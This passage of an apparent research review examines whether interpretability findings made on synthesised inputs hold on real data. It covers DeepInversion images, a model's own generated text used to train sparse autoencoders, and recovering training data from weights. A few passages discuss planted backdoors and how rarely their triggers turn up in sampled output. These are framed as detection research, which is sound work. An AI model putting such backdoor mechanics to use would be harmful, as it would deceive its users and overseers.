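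Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy by taking the two photographs from opposite extremes of the channel's range, so the accuracies are closer to an upper limit than to what an analyst should expect on typical photographs. The natural references also had an advantage, because they came from the same collection as the photographs that participants judged. Borowski and colleagues consider this fair, since an explanation is meant to describe what the unit does on natural images. But an analyst without data would not have those references, so the relevant comparison for that analyst is between 72% or 82% and chance.

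Geirhos and colleagues describe a 2021 follow-up, also led by Zimmermann, that again found natural images more helpful. It found no evidence that visualisations gave people a better causal understanding of a unit than simple alternatives did.

### Visualisations anchored to real images

Newer methods produce images that activate networks more naturally, but they get there by using real images. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph $x_0$ instead of noise and looks for the image $x$ that maximises

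$$f_v(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\lVert f_\ell(\tau(x)) - f_\ell(\tau(x_0))\rVert .$$

Here $f_v$ is the activation of the chosen feature, $f_\ell$ gives the activations of an early layer, and $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise. The second term keeps the early layer's activations close to those the photograph produces.

The paper repeated the activation-similarity check on these images, using Pearson correlation instead of Spearman. Conventional visualisations again did badly. The accentuated photographs correlated more strongly with photographs of their class than those photographs did with one another.

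That result is weaker than it sounds, because an image can score above 1 by activating only what is typical of a class and leaving out the variation between photographs. Suppose the activations for every photograph of a class consist of a common pattern plus independent variation with three times the variance. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.25, but the common pattern alone has a correlation of 0.5 with each of them. DeepInversion images, with their clear objects and plain backgrounds, could score above 1 in the same way.

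*Feature Accentuation* also shows how a natural-looking result can mislead. Accentuating the school-bus class in a photograph of an iguana produces school-bus features, although the iguana had inhibited that class. The paper therefore hides changes in regions that did not contribute to the feature's original activation. In a test similar to the one by Borowski and colleagues, but with harder choices, people were right 58.4% of the time with accentuated images, 55.9% with strongly activating photographs and 50.3% with no explanation. The paper reports a statistically significant advantage, but each figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

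*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of a synthesised image to those of about 50 real images. For each channel, it sorts both sets of activations, then reduces the differences between values of the same rank. This matches the whole distribution of activations, whereas DeepInversion matches only its mean and variance.

They compared their images with DeepInversion's. In a two-dimensional map of late-layer features, DeepInversion's images of five dog breeds fell among the photographs of the right breeds, while conventional visualisations collapsed to a point far from any photograph. This suggests that DeepInversion's images activate the late layers more naturally. It is weaker evidence about the middle layers, where conventional visualisations did worst in the check by Geirhos and colleagues.

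Görgün and colleagues also used CLIP, which did not learn from ImageNet labels, to classify images made from two ImageNet networks.

| Images | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs the network classified correctly | 69.11% | 70.64% |
| VITAL | 66.62% | 58.70% |
| DeepInversion | 29.90% | 10.00% |

Other ImageNet classifiers recognised at least 80% of the DeepInversion images made by Yin and colleagues. CLIP's much lower rates are consistent with the concern that ImageNet classifiers share patterns that other observers do not recognise. However, batch size strongly affects recognition, and Görgün and colleagues optimised 64 images at a time, while Yin and colleagues optimised 1,216. With one image per batch, CLIP recognised only 4.73% of the DeepInversion images from the ResNet-50.

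Görgün and colleagues also found a drawback to matching activations. A unit that detects birds' beaks may often be active alongside channels that respond to grass, because many birds stand on grass. Matching all the channels adds grass to the visualisation, even if the grass has no effect on the unit. Their method therefore weights each activation by its estimated contribution to the unit. DeepInversion has no such weighting, so its images can activate the usual channels without showing which of them matter.

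### Why DeepInversion images need their own test

Defenders of data-free interpretation can reasonably reply that most of this evidence concerns the wrong kind of image. Geirhos et al. and Borowski et al. used images optimised for one unit or channel, with nothing to keep the rest of the network's activations realistic. DeepInversion constrains every batch-normalised channel, including those in the middle layers, where visualisations did worst. The failure of images made without this constraint therefore does not show that images made with it would also fail.

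But the constraint does not guarantee success, because it applies to the batch as a whole. Suppose one channel responds to fur and another to wheels. Their activations are $(1,0)$ on a photograph of a dog and $(0,1)$ on a photograph of a car. If the synthesised images swapped these activations, the means and variances would be the same, but the dog image would activate the wheel channel. The classification loss discourages this only if the swap changes the predicted class, and later layers could compensate for it. Experiments are needed to determine whether the optimisation finds such solutions in practice.

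### Layer sensitivity and pruning

The closest direct test comes from quantisation. Cai, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *ZeroQ*, wanted to store the more sensitive layers of a network with more bits. They measured the sensitivity of layer $i$ by quantising that layer alone to $k$ bits and calculating how much the output probabilities changed:

$$\Omega_i(k) = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_j),\,p_i^{(k)}(x_j)\big).$$

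Here $p$ denotes the original network's probabilities and $p_i^{(k)}$ those of the network with layer $i$ quantised. This test is causal because it damages one layer and measures the effect on the output.

For a ResNet-50 with layers quantised to 4 bits, Cai and colleagues plotted each layer's sensitivity on training photographs, on random noise and on images synthesised to match the network's saved statistics. The curve for the matched images closely followed the one for photographs. Noise gave a different curve and reversed the order of the first three layers. The matched images were made without target classes or an image prior, so the agreement did not depend on recognisable objects.

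Cai and colleagues then used each set of images to choose the number of bits for each layer, with an average of 4 bits per weight. The table gives the resulting ImageNet accuracies.

| Images used | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 75.44% | 66.73% |
| Matched to saved statistics | 75.80% | 68.83% |
| Training photographs | 75.95% | 69.06% |

These accuracies are weaker evidence than the curves, because the same images also set the ranges of the activations. They are also not very sensitive to errors in the ranking. With noise, some layers of the ResNet-50 were ranked in the wrong order, but accuracy was only about half a percentage point lower than with photographs. Choosing the bits at random gave an average accuracy of 6.86%, so even noise was enough to find most of what mattered about the layers.

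A layer is also much larger than a typical mechanism. Some layers of a ResNet-50 have 2,048 channels, and the network could rely on different channels for photographs and synthesised images even if the layer's overall sensitivity is the same for both. Rounding weights to 4 bits is a mild intervention, and removing a unit might have different effects.

Pruning could provide evidence about individual filters, but the published results do not separate it from the effects of retraining. Yin and colleagues used DeepInversion images to rank all the filters in a ResNet-50 by importance, then removed the lowest-ranked ones. They did not compare this ranking with one from photographs. They reported accuracy after 30 passes of fine-tuning on the same source of images used for the ranking, so the accuracy gap between synthesised and real images could come from a worse choice of filters to remove, poorer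 retraining, or both. Ranking the filters with one source and fine-tuning with the other would separate these causes.

Successful pruning with synthesised images would be weak evidence that mechanisms found on them hold on natural images, because pruning can also work with images that contain no information from the network or its training data. *Post-training deep neural network pruning via layer-wise calibration* (2021) removed half of a network's weights using computer-generated fractals as inputs, and accuracy fell by only 1 to 3 percentage points. The fractals worked better than white noise, and adding random colours to them improved the results further.

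A limited literature search found no study that compares the importance of individual filters on DeepInversion images with their importance on real photographs. It also found no study that traces a circuit (a group of connected units that performs some function) on one type of image and tests it on the other.

### An experiment that would decide it

Researchers could run such a study on a network with public training data and batch normalisation, such as a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They would synthesise a large set of images with DeepInversion and set aside two separate samples of photographs. To keep the procedure data-free, they would have to choose all of DeepInversion's coefficients without using those photographs or a student network's accuracy on real data.

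They could first repeat the activation-similarity check, both position by position and with each channel averaged over positions. Comparing the two samples of photographs would show how much agreement to expect from real data.

To test causal effects, they could remove one filter at a time and measure its importance on a set of images $D$ as

$$I_i(D) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x),\,p_{-i}(x)\big)\big],$$

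where $p_{-i}$ gives the output probabilities when filter $i$'s activation stays fixed at its saved mean. The intervention would therefore be identical for synthesised and real images. The researchers would then compare the ranking of filters on DeepInversion images with the ranking on photographs, and compare that agreement with the agreement between the two samples of photographs.

They would need to do this for each class as well as overall, because a filter that matters for only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes contributes very little to an average over all of them. Two rankings could therefore agree well overall and still differ on many specialised filters.

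Noise, shader patterns and unrelated photographs should go through the same procedure. If noise produced nearly the same ranking as photographs, a good result for DeepInversion would mostly show that importance depends little on the inputs. Comparing DeepInversion with ordinary feature visualisations would show how much the saved statistics help.

For circuits, the researchers could use only synthesised images to find a small set of filters that preserves the network's output for a class when all the other filters are held at their saved means. They would then run photographs through the network with the same filters held fixed. If the circuit did not preserve the output on photographs, it would be missing something the network uses to process them.

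The final part would adapt Borowski and colleagues' task. The references for each channel would be the images that activate it most and least out of the whole synthesised set. Participants would write down what they think the channel detects before seeing any photographs, then predict its activation on new photographs. These should include photographs with intermediate activations and photographs, such as those of cows on beaches, that separate features which usually occur together.

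Planting a mechanism would make the test stricter, because the researchers would know the right answer. They could, for example, train another network on photographs with a small yellow square added to 1% of the images in one class, and check that the network relies on the square when it is present. An analyst with only the synthesised images would then try to find that dependence. Repeating this with squares in 10% and 0.1% of the images would show how common a feature has to be before inversion reveals the mechanism that uses it.

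## Using a language model's own text in place of its pretraining data

A language model generates text in ordinary use, so anyone with its weights can produce as much text as their computing resources allow. An analyst with an image classifier instead has to search for inputs and then check how closely they resemble photographs. The language model's text follows the distribution the model learned, which differs in several ways from the distribution of its pretraining data. A sample of practical size may also contain none of the rare patterns an analyst most wants to find.

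### Sampling without inversion

A language model assigns a probability to a sequence of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$ by multiplying its next-token probabilities:

$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The first factor depends only on a beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that precedes the text and has no content. To draw a sample, one gives the model this marker and lets it generate until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (Bansal and Sanghavi, 2025) calls the result context-free text. It is an exact draw from $p_\theta$, whereas sampling from a classifier's implicit density takes many noisy steps and gives approximate draws.

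Pretraining also determines this distribution much more firmly than classification determines a density over images. If $q$ is the distribution of the training text, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[-\log p_\theta(x)] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q,\,p_\theta).$$

The entropy $H(q)$ does not depend on the model, and the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Adding the same function to all of a classifier's logits changes its implicit density without changing its loss. In a language model, the same shift changes neither the density nor the loss, because the density consists entirely of softmax probabilities.

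Some errors still raise the loss very little. Suppose a model matches its training data perfectly, except that 5% of the documents it generates are nonsense. The divergence is then at most $-\ln 0.95$, or about 0.05 nats per document (a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). Spread over 1,000 tokens, this is 0.00005 nats per token, while a small model's total loss is around 3. Getting the frequency of rare material wrong has an even smaller effect. If one training document in ten million contains some pattern and the model generates it a tenth as often, the loss rises by about $1.4\times10^{-7}$ nats per document.

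### Variety and sampling settings

When an open model's training data is public, researchers can compare the model's text with that data directly. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) took prefixes of three to five tokens from the training data of three model families and compared the next two to four tokens in the data with the models' continuations. They used similarities between texts to estimate an effective number of distinct continuations, excluding variety explained by the prefixes.

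| Source of the continuations | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 338.6 | 262.6 | 260.0 |
| Plain sampling | 297.3 | 241.8 | 238.5 |
| Nucleus sampling | 287.3 | 232.2 | 229.6 |
| Always the likeliest token | 218.9 | 176.4 | 179.4 |

Plain sampling draws each token with exactly the probability the model gives it, so the 8% to 12% shortfall in that row comes from the models, not the sampling settings. But the continuations are only a few tokens long, so the result may not hold for whole documents.

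Common sampling settings reduce variety further. Nucleus sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a chosen total probability. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the last one falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 820,000. Nucleus sampling with a limit of 0.9 removes it. A rare phrase disappears from the output if nucleus sampling removes even one of its tokens, so sampling at a temperature of 1 with no truncation is better for finding rare behaviour.

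Judging longer texts requires a measure that compares whole collections of them. *SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening et al., 2026) represents each text by the hidden states that a fixed transformer computes at every position in the text, then measures the distance between two collections. This distance is designed to reflect both the quality of the generated texts and how much of the real distribution they cover. An older measure, MAUVE, usually represents each text by only the hidden state at its last position. In the paper's tests, the new distance detected random replacements of tokens near the beginning of texts, but MAUVE did not.

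Kornhardt and colleagues also explain why generative perplexity, a popular alternative, is unsuitable for this purpose. It measures how well a reference model predicts the generated text, and lower values are supposed to be better. Like the Inception score for images, it involves no comparison with real data. When the researchers replaced a growing share of a sample with copies of a single text, the sample's perplexity improved. With GPT-2 Large as the reference, text from GPT-2 Large scored 7.5, better than the 8.5 for text from the more capable GPT-2 XL.

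### What models write without a topic

Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant or a reasoning model, changes the text much more visibly. Bansal and Sanghavi print one example from a pretrained model and one from a reasoning model, both generated from the start marker alone, with no question. OLMo-1B, which had only pretraining, began a passage about how the coronavirus pandemic had changed people's lives. The reasoning model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, began with a remark about the imprint on a copy of a book and then wrote "Wait", a word common in its reasoning.

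In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) collected 256,000 samples from 16 open-weight models, which they describe as reasoning, hybrid and standard instruct models. They left out the chat template, the fixed formatting that marks the user's and the assistant's turns. Each sample began with one of 36 neutral openings, such as "Actually," or a punctuation mark.

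Topics varied widely between model families. Programming and mathematics made up 51.7% of the text from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, but only 22.7% for Qwen and 19.9% for DeepSeek. Llama's most common topic was literature, at 9.1%. Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions, which Kwon and Zou suspect reflects heavy use of them in training. This is plausible, but the text alone is not enough to tell whether a topic is common because of pretraining or later training.

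How often a model writes about a topic is also a poor guide to what it knows. Less than 0.2% of the text GPT-OSS generated was about law, the lowest share of any family, yet Kwon and Zou note that its results on legal benchmarks are not necessarily worse. An analyst who sampled text from it without specifying a topic would collect few activations from whatever mechanisms it uses for legal questions.

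In 6.8% of the samples, the text fell into a loop, repeating a phrase at least five times in a row. The share ranged from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen, and more than 96% of the loops continued until the token limit. An analyst who keeps this text gives a handful of phrases far more weight than they have in real documents. A simple rule is enough to remove it, but the rule has to come from outside the model. These figures come from nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, and plain sampling from the start marker alone might give different ones.

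Adding the chat template also narrows the output. Kwon and Zou found that models given a neutral opening inside a template often replied with a short request for clarification. Explicitly inviting models to write freely does not produce anything like a pretraining corpus either. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) let each of 20 models write 20 essays on any topic. Of these 400 essays, 38 were about memory, a share unlikely in any general corpus, and 28 were about attention. Informational writing was rare.

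Some of this narrowness may come from choices a model makes before it writes anything. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) studies open prompts such as "Think of a food", where a model can spread its probability over many foods or commit to one before its first token. When the researchers supplied the beginning of an answer on a different topic, the rest of the output became less predictable, even when the same model had written that beginning.

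A chat template can also give access to a different part of the training data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) used the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, whose post-training data is public. They gave it only the start marker and the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model wrote a user's question and an answer to it. The researchers turned each sample into a vector that represents its meaning and found the most similar example among 939,000 from the model's supervised fine-tuning. The average similarity was 0.892, compared with 0.857 for samples from the start marker alone. Without scores for the pretrained model or for unrelated text, it is hard to say how close 0.857 is, but the difference shows that the opening tokens help determine which stage of training the text resembles.

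Many of the samples were near-copies. One reproduced an arithmetic problem, its correct answer and its explanation, but changed the wrong multiple-choice options. String matching gave that pair a similarity of about 0.70, well below the usual threshold of 0.9 for memorised text. Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching misses at least 90% of what their method finds.

They also used about 930,000 generated examples to fine-tune the smaller OLMo 2 7B. On most of eight benchmarks, it performed about as well as a model fine-tuned on the original data. The main exception was a test of instruction following, where it scored 50.3% and the model fine-tuned on the original data scored 66.2%. The larger model reproduced some of the original examples closely and others hardly at all, and it was more likely to reproduce an example if similar ones also appeared earlier in training.

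### How often rare patterns appear

If a pattern occurs with frequency $f$ per token, a sample of $N$ tokens contains it $fN$ times on average. When occurrences are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$1-(1-f)^N \approx 1-e^{-fN}.$$

The table applies this to 100 million tokens, a typical size for the SAE experiments described below.

| Frequency of the pattern | Expected occurrences | Chance of at least one | Tokens needed for a 95% chance |
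|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 100 | nearly 100% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 99.995% | 30 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 | 63% | 300 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1 | 9.5% | 3 billion |

The pattern in the last row would appear about 10,000 times in 10 trillion tokens of pretraining data. That may well be enough for a model to learn a mechanism for it, but an analyst with 100 million tokens would probably never see that mechanism in use.

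Real patterns also cluster, which makes them easier to miss. Suppose a pattern occurs once in 10 million tokens on average, but always ten times within a single document. A sample of 100 million tokens then contains one such document on average, and the chance of missing the pattern rises from 0.005% to 37%.

Seeing a pattern once is rarely enough to analyse it. Zhong and Raghunathan's analysis, for example, detected a backdoor from 313 triggered prompts but not from 10. If a triggered prompt appeared once in every 10 million tokens of a model's output, collecting 313 would take about 3 billion tokens, and the prompts would be mixed with far more ordinary text than in that experiment.

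SAEs need repeated examples too. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on different amounts of web text and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction was often close to the reference after 5 million tokens, but individual features took much longer to settle. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features closely matched a feature in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. The experiment did not measure rare features separately, but it shows that an SAE can reconstruct well on average long before its features are stable.

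A planted trigger may be even rarer in a model's output than it was in training. Supervised fine-tuning usually computes the loss only on the response, as in Bansal and Sanghavi's definition. A model can therefore learn to respond to a trigger in the prompt without being directly trained to write the trigger.

Some prompts become easier to sample even when the training objective does not directly reward writing them. Barbero and colleagues examined Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer mathematical questions, and found that the likelihood of some questions rose from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$ during this training. If these are the probabilities of writing the whole question after the opening of the chat template, the expected number of samples needed to produce one copy fell from 100 billion to 100,000. This makes it feasible to find some training prompts by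 sampling, but a backdoor trigger may not be among them.

Raising the temperature makes the model produce more rare patterns from training, but also more nonsense. Prompting the model with a suspected topic is more efficient, but only if the analyst already knows what to suspect. The remaining option is to look for traces of the training data in the weights, without sampling.

### Compressing and fine-tuning with self-generated text

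Engineers used self-generated text to compress models before researchers used it to train SAEs. In *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning*, Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2024) generated calibration text from the start marker alone. They tested five models with the compression methods AWQ and GPTQ, which store weights in 4 bits, and SparseGPT and Wanda, which remove two of every four weights.

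Every calibration set contained 128 examples of 2,048 tokens. The real text came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, or WikiText, a selection of high-quality Wikipedia articles. The researchers also tested random tokens and Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, stories and blog posts written by a larger model. The table gives average accuracy on a set of language tasks after pruning with SparseGPT, one of the two methods most affected by the choice of text.

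| Calibration text | Gemma 2B | Phi-2 | OPT 6.7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 50.8% | 56.4% | 52.7% | 56.8% | 53.8% |
| C4 | 49.7% | 54.3% | 52.8% | 57.3% | 54.8% |
| WikiText | 48.3% | 53.3% | 51.6% | 55.5% | 52.6% |
| Cosmopedia | 47.7% | 52.3% | 50.9% | 55.1% | 50.9% |
| Random tokens | 43.4% | 50.1% | 47.7% | 53.0% | 47.3% |
| No pruning | 60.7% | 65.8% | 57.4% | 67.4% | 67.8% |

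In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and method, a model's own text did at least as well as the other synthetic sources. It did at least as well as the better of the two real corpora in 11 combinations, but did worse in all eight that used Mistral and Llama, the two largest models. Of the models in the table, Phi-2 benefited most. Much of its training data was synthetic, so ordinary web pages may represent that data less well than Phi-2's own output does.

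Gemma, Mistral and Llama were trained on text in several languages, so the researchers limited the first generated token to a list of common English words to make the output suit English tests. The samples from these models therefore follow an altered version of each model's distribution.

Compression is also an easy test for generated text to pass. With AWQ, even models calibrated on random tokens scored at most 1.1 percentage points lower than those calibrated on the better real corpus. A calibration set of 262,144 tokens has less than a 3% chance of containing a pattern that occurs once in 10 million tokens, so good results depend almost entirely on common patterns.

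More recently, Bansal and Sanghavi used context-free text to stop models from losing old abilities during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B on mathematical problems and R1-Distill-Llama-8B on medical ones, mixing each model's own text into the new data. OLMo-1B's pretraining data is public, so they also tried replaying some of it in place of the model's text. They report that the model's own text protected its earlier abilities better than the pretraining data did.

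Their derivation explains how this can happen. Let $\theta^*$ be the original weights and $\theta$ the weights during fine-tuning. They want to limit the divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta^*},p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\theta^*}}[\log p_{\theta^*}(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\theta^*}}[\log p_\theta(x)].$$

Only the last term changes during fine-tuning, and it equals the ordinary pretraining loss on text from the original model. When fine-tuning starts, the expected gradient of this loss is zero, because

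$$\sum_x p_{\theta^*}(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\Big|_{\theta=\theta^*} = \nabla_\theta\sum_x p_\theta(x)\Big|_{\theta=\theta^*} = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

On average, the model's own text therefore only resists changes to the weights. Real pretraining text can still pull the weights towards a better fit to that text, which isn't the goal here. The advantage of self-generated text in this task shows that it represents the model well, but not that it resembles the training data, since a model that had learned a badly distorted version of its corpus would benefit in the same way.

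### FaithfulSAE

Cho and colleagues tested whether self-generated text also gives better SAEs. For each dataset, they trained two SAEs with different random seeds and measured how many features they shared. Every feature has a decoder vector, the direction it contributes to the reconstructed activations. They paired the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximise the total cosine similarity between decoder vectors, and counted a pair as shared if its similarity was at least 0.7. A high share suggests that the features depend more on the model and the text than on the random seed.

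The first comparison used two Pythia models without instruction tuning and three collections of instructions with responses. The models had presumably seen little text of this kind.

| Text used to train the SAEs | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.715 | 0.291 |
| The other Pythia model's | 0.689 | 0.229 |
| Alpaca | 0.714 | 0.223 |
| Open-Instruct | 0.713 | 0.221 |
| FLAN | 0.611 | 0.128 |

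For Pythia 2.8B, the model's own text gave clearly more agreement than any of the instruction datasets. For Pythia 1.4B, only FLAN gave much less agreement than the model's own text.

Cho and colleagues take these results as evidence that SAEs become less stable when the text is further from what the model learned. The second row complicates any claim about the training distribution itself. Both models learned from the same corpus, and the larger one presumably fits it better. Yet in the smaller model, the larger model's text gave less agreement than the smaller model's own text or two of the instruction datasets did. The benefit of using a model's own text therefore seems to be at least partly specific to that model.

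Self-generated text did worse against ordinary web text. The next table compares self-generated text with the Pile, a large mixed corpus, and FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages.

| Model | Own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.526 | 0.541 | 0.521 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 0.552 | 0.578 | 0.579 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.388 | 0.389 | 0.423 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 0.184 | 0.222 | 0.225 |
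| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.091 | 0.107 | 0.094 |

In four of the five models, SAEs trained on self-generated text agreed less than those trained on either web corpus. Each figure comes from a single pair of seeds, so small differences such as 0.388 versus 0.389 mean little, but overall the results do not favour self-generated text.

One likely reason is limited coverage. The samples included more than 93% of each model's vocabulary, but their first tokens covered only 21.5% of it for GPT-2 and 0.4% for Gemma 2B, or about 1,000 of 256,000 tokens. Gemma's narrow range doesn't just reflect the model's own predictions, since its sampled first tokens diverged from them by 2.24 nats, compared with 0.26 for GPT-2. Cho and colleagues suggest larger samples, a higher temperature or a more even choice of first tokens, but the last two would increase variety by moving the text away from the model's actual distribution.

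The number of documents matters as well as the number of tokens. At 512 tokens each, 100 million tokens make up fewer than 200,000 documents, so a topic that the model generates text about once in a million documents has only about an 18% chance of appearing in any of them.

The SAEs trained on self-generated text gave the highest classification accuracy in 12 of 18 comparisons, which covered six models and three tasks. The tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews and of Yelp reviews, and deciding whether a sentence is grammatical. On the grammar task, they gave the highest accuracy for all six models. To measure accuracy, the researchers replaced a model's activations on labelled text with an SAE's reconstruction of them, then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input, to predict the label.

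Nine of the 12 wins for self-generated text were by less than 0.6 percentage points over the better web corpus, and one of them was by 0.01 points. The largest difference was in favor of web text. Gemma 2B's accuracy on film reviews was 77.3% with self-generated text and 83.9% with FineWeb. Averaged over all 18 cases, accuracy was 81.0% for self-generated text, 80.9% for FineWeb and 80.8% for the Pile. Self-generated text therefore worked about as well as web text, which is still useful for someone who has no suitable corpus.

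The last measure is the number of fake features, which Cho and colleagues define as features that respond to more than 10% of random token sequences. Such features are often hard to interpret. SAEs trained on self-generated text had fewer of them in five of seven models. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the number fell from about 90 of 16,384 features to 68, so fewer than 1% of the features were fake with either training text.

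The two exceptions were the Pythia models, which were trained only on the Pile. Self-generated text gave slightly more fake features than the Pile for Pythia 2.8B, and the same number for Pythia 1.4B. Self-generated text therefore had no advantage on this measure when the comparison corpus was the model's real training data.

Cho and colleagues did not test instruction-tuned or reasoning models, whose unprompted text is often least like a pretraining corpus. They also did not examine what individual features mean. They measured how stable the features are, how much information they preserve and how they respond to noise, but a feature could do well on all three measures without helping anyone explain the model.

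### Features in models trained on their own output

A more drastic use of self-generated text is to train the model on it repeatedly. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this for five generations with Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. In each generation, they sampled about 5.1 million tokens from the current model, beginning from the start marker, at temperature 1 with no truncation, and then trained the model further on those tokens. They gave a control model the same amount of training on fresh text from the Pile.

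By the fifth generation, perplexity on real text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. A model's own text has an expected gradient of zero at the start of each generation, so unlimited samples would leave the model unchanged. Much of the damage therefore probably comes from the limited samples and from noise that accumulates over the generations. For instance, a pattern that occurs once in 10 million tokens has only a 40% chance of appearing in a sample of 5.1 million, and a model trained on a sample without it is less likely to keep producing it.

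The researchers then applied SAEs trained on the original models to each later generation. For Pythia, reconstruction got steadily worse relative to the control. For Gemma, the change was small in an early layer and large in a late one. Fine-tuning the SAEs on the new activations removed most of the difference in both models.

But even when reconstruction was good, the features were sometimes less useful than before. Gupte and colleagues trained probes on 35 classification tasks, using either all the SAE features or only the one, two or five most relevant. In Pythia, probes on all the features did about as well as in the control, but probes on the top few did worse, even after the SAE had been fine-tuned. The information was still present but spread over more features. Gemma showed no consistent loss in probe performance once its SAEs had been adapted. Tests that removed features and measured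 the effect gave mixed results for both models. Each sequence of models came from a single training run.

A linear autoencoder shows how reconstruction can recover while the features change. Suppose its decoder is a matrix $W$ with orthonormal columns, so that it reconstructs an activation $h$ as $WW^{\top}h$. Rotating the features with an orthogonal matrix $Q$ gives a new decoder $WQ$, but

$$(WQ)(WQ)^{\top} = WQQ^{\top}W^{\top} = WW^{\top},$$

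and every reconstruction is the same as before. A concept that had activated one feature with strength 1 might now activate two with strength 0.71 each. A probe that reads both features loses nothing, while a person inspecting either one would find a weaker connection to the concept.

This study examines models that changed by training on their own text, while Cho and colleagues studied fixed models. The distinction between reconstruction and usable features applies to both. Cho and colleagues gave their probes the full reconstruction, so they could not have detected information spread over many features.

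### Testing probes and circuits on real text

Cho and colleagues also tested their SAEs on text that the models had not generated, from FineWeb, the Pile, OpenWebText and TinyStories. They replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much the model's next-token predictions worsened. SAEs trained on self-generated text preserved the predictions about as well as SAEs trained on the Pile, and their performance varied less between datasets than that of SAEs trained on FineWeb. This suggests that a dictionary learned from a model's own text can represent activations on real text. As with images, though, a mechanism carries over only if real inputs use the same parts of the network with the same effects, and average prediction loss is too coarse to establish that.

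A direct test would train a probe on activations from a model's own text, then apply it unchanged to real documents. Self-generated text has no labels, so people or another model would have to supply them. The main danger is that the probe learns a shortcut that works only on the generated text. If a model expresses disappointment in nearly the same words every time, a probe for negative reviews could learn to detect those words and miss real reviews that complain in other ways. Its accuracy on held-out self-generated text would still be high. Probes trained on a separate sample of real text would show what accuracy to expect when the training and test text come from the same source.

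For circuits, researchers could adapt the experiment proposed for image classifiers by finding each circuit on self-generated text and testing it on real text. Pythia and OLMo are good candidates because their training data is public, which would also let researchers count how often each behaviour's typical patterns occurred in training. If coverage is the main limitation of self-generated text, circuits for common patterns should work almost equally well on both kinds of text, and circuits for rarer patterns should fail more often. Failures on common patterns would instead suggest that the model processes its own text differently from other people's.

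## Inferring what a model was trained on directly from its weights

Several methods look for traces of the training data in the weights, without generating inputs. They have had some success finding useful substitutes for fine-tuning data and locating what fine-tuning changed. But identifying the training data usually requires a collection of real text to compare with, or a reader who already knows what to expect.

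### Selecting documents that match a weight change

Developers often release a model's weights from both before and after fine-tuning. The difference between the two is the sum of the updates made on the fine-tuning data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin et al., 2025) searches a public collection of text for documents that would have moved the base model's weights in the same direction. The method selects existing documents because text consists of discrete tokens, which can't be adjusted gradually the way KKT reconstruction adjusts an image's pixels.

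Let $\theta_0$ be the base weights and $\theta_f$ the fine-tuned ones. A gradient step on document $x$ moves the weights along $-\nabla_\theta\ell(x;\theta_0)$, where $\ell$ is the loss. A natural score for the document is therefore

$$s(x) = -\nabla_\theta\ell(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta_f-\theta_0).$$

Selecting the documents with the highest scores works badly because they tend to resemble one another. Suppose fine-tuning changed two weights by $(1,1)$, and training steps on three documents would change them by $(2,\,0.9)$, $(2,\,0.8)$ and $(0.5,\,2)$. The documents score 2.9, 2.8 and 2.5, so the first two would be selected. Their total, $(4,\,1.7)$, has a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the actual change, while the first and third documents together give $(2.5,\,2.9)$, with a similarity of 0.997.

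Morris and colleagues' algorithm, SELECT, therefore adds documents one at a time and keeps a running total of their gradients. The objective in their paper is a plain sum of scores, so simply picking the top-scoring documents would maximise it. Building the set gradually presumably helps because the algorithm compares directions, as in the example.

The method runs both models on real text rather than synthesised inputs. In the classification tests, the candidate documents have no labels, so the fine-tuned model first predicts one for each. The algorithm then computes each document's gradient at several points on the line between $\theta_0$ and $\theta_f$, because gradients change during training. To save time and memory, it uses only the last layer's gradients and compresses each one to 4,096 numbers with a random projection that roughly preserves dot products.

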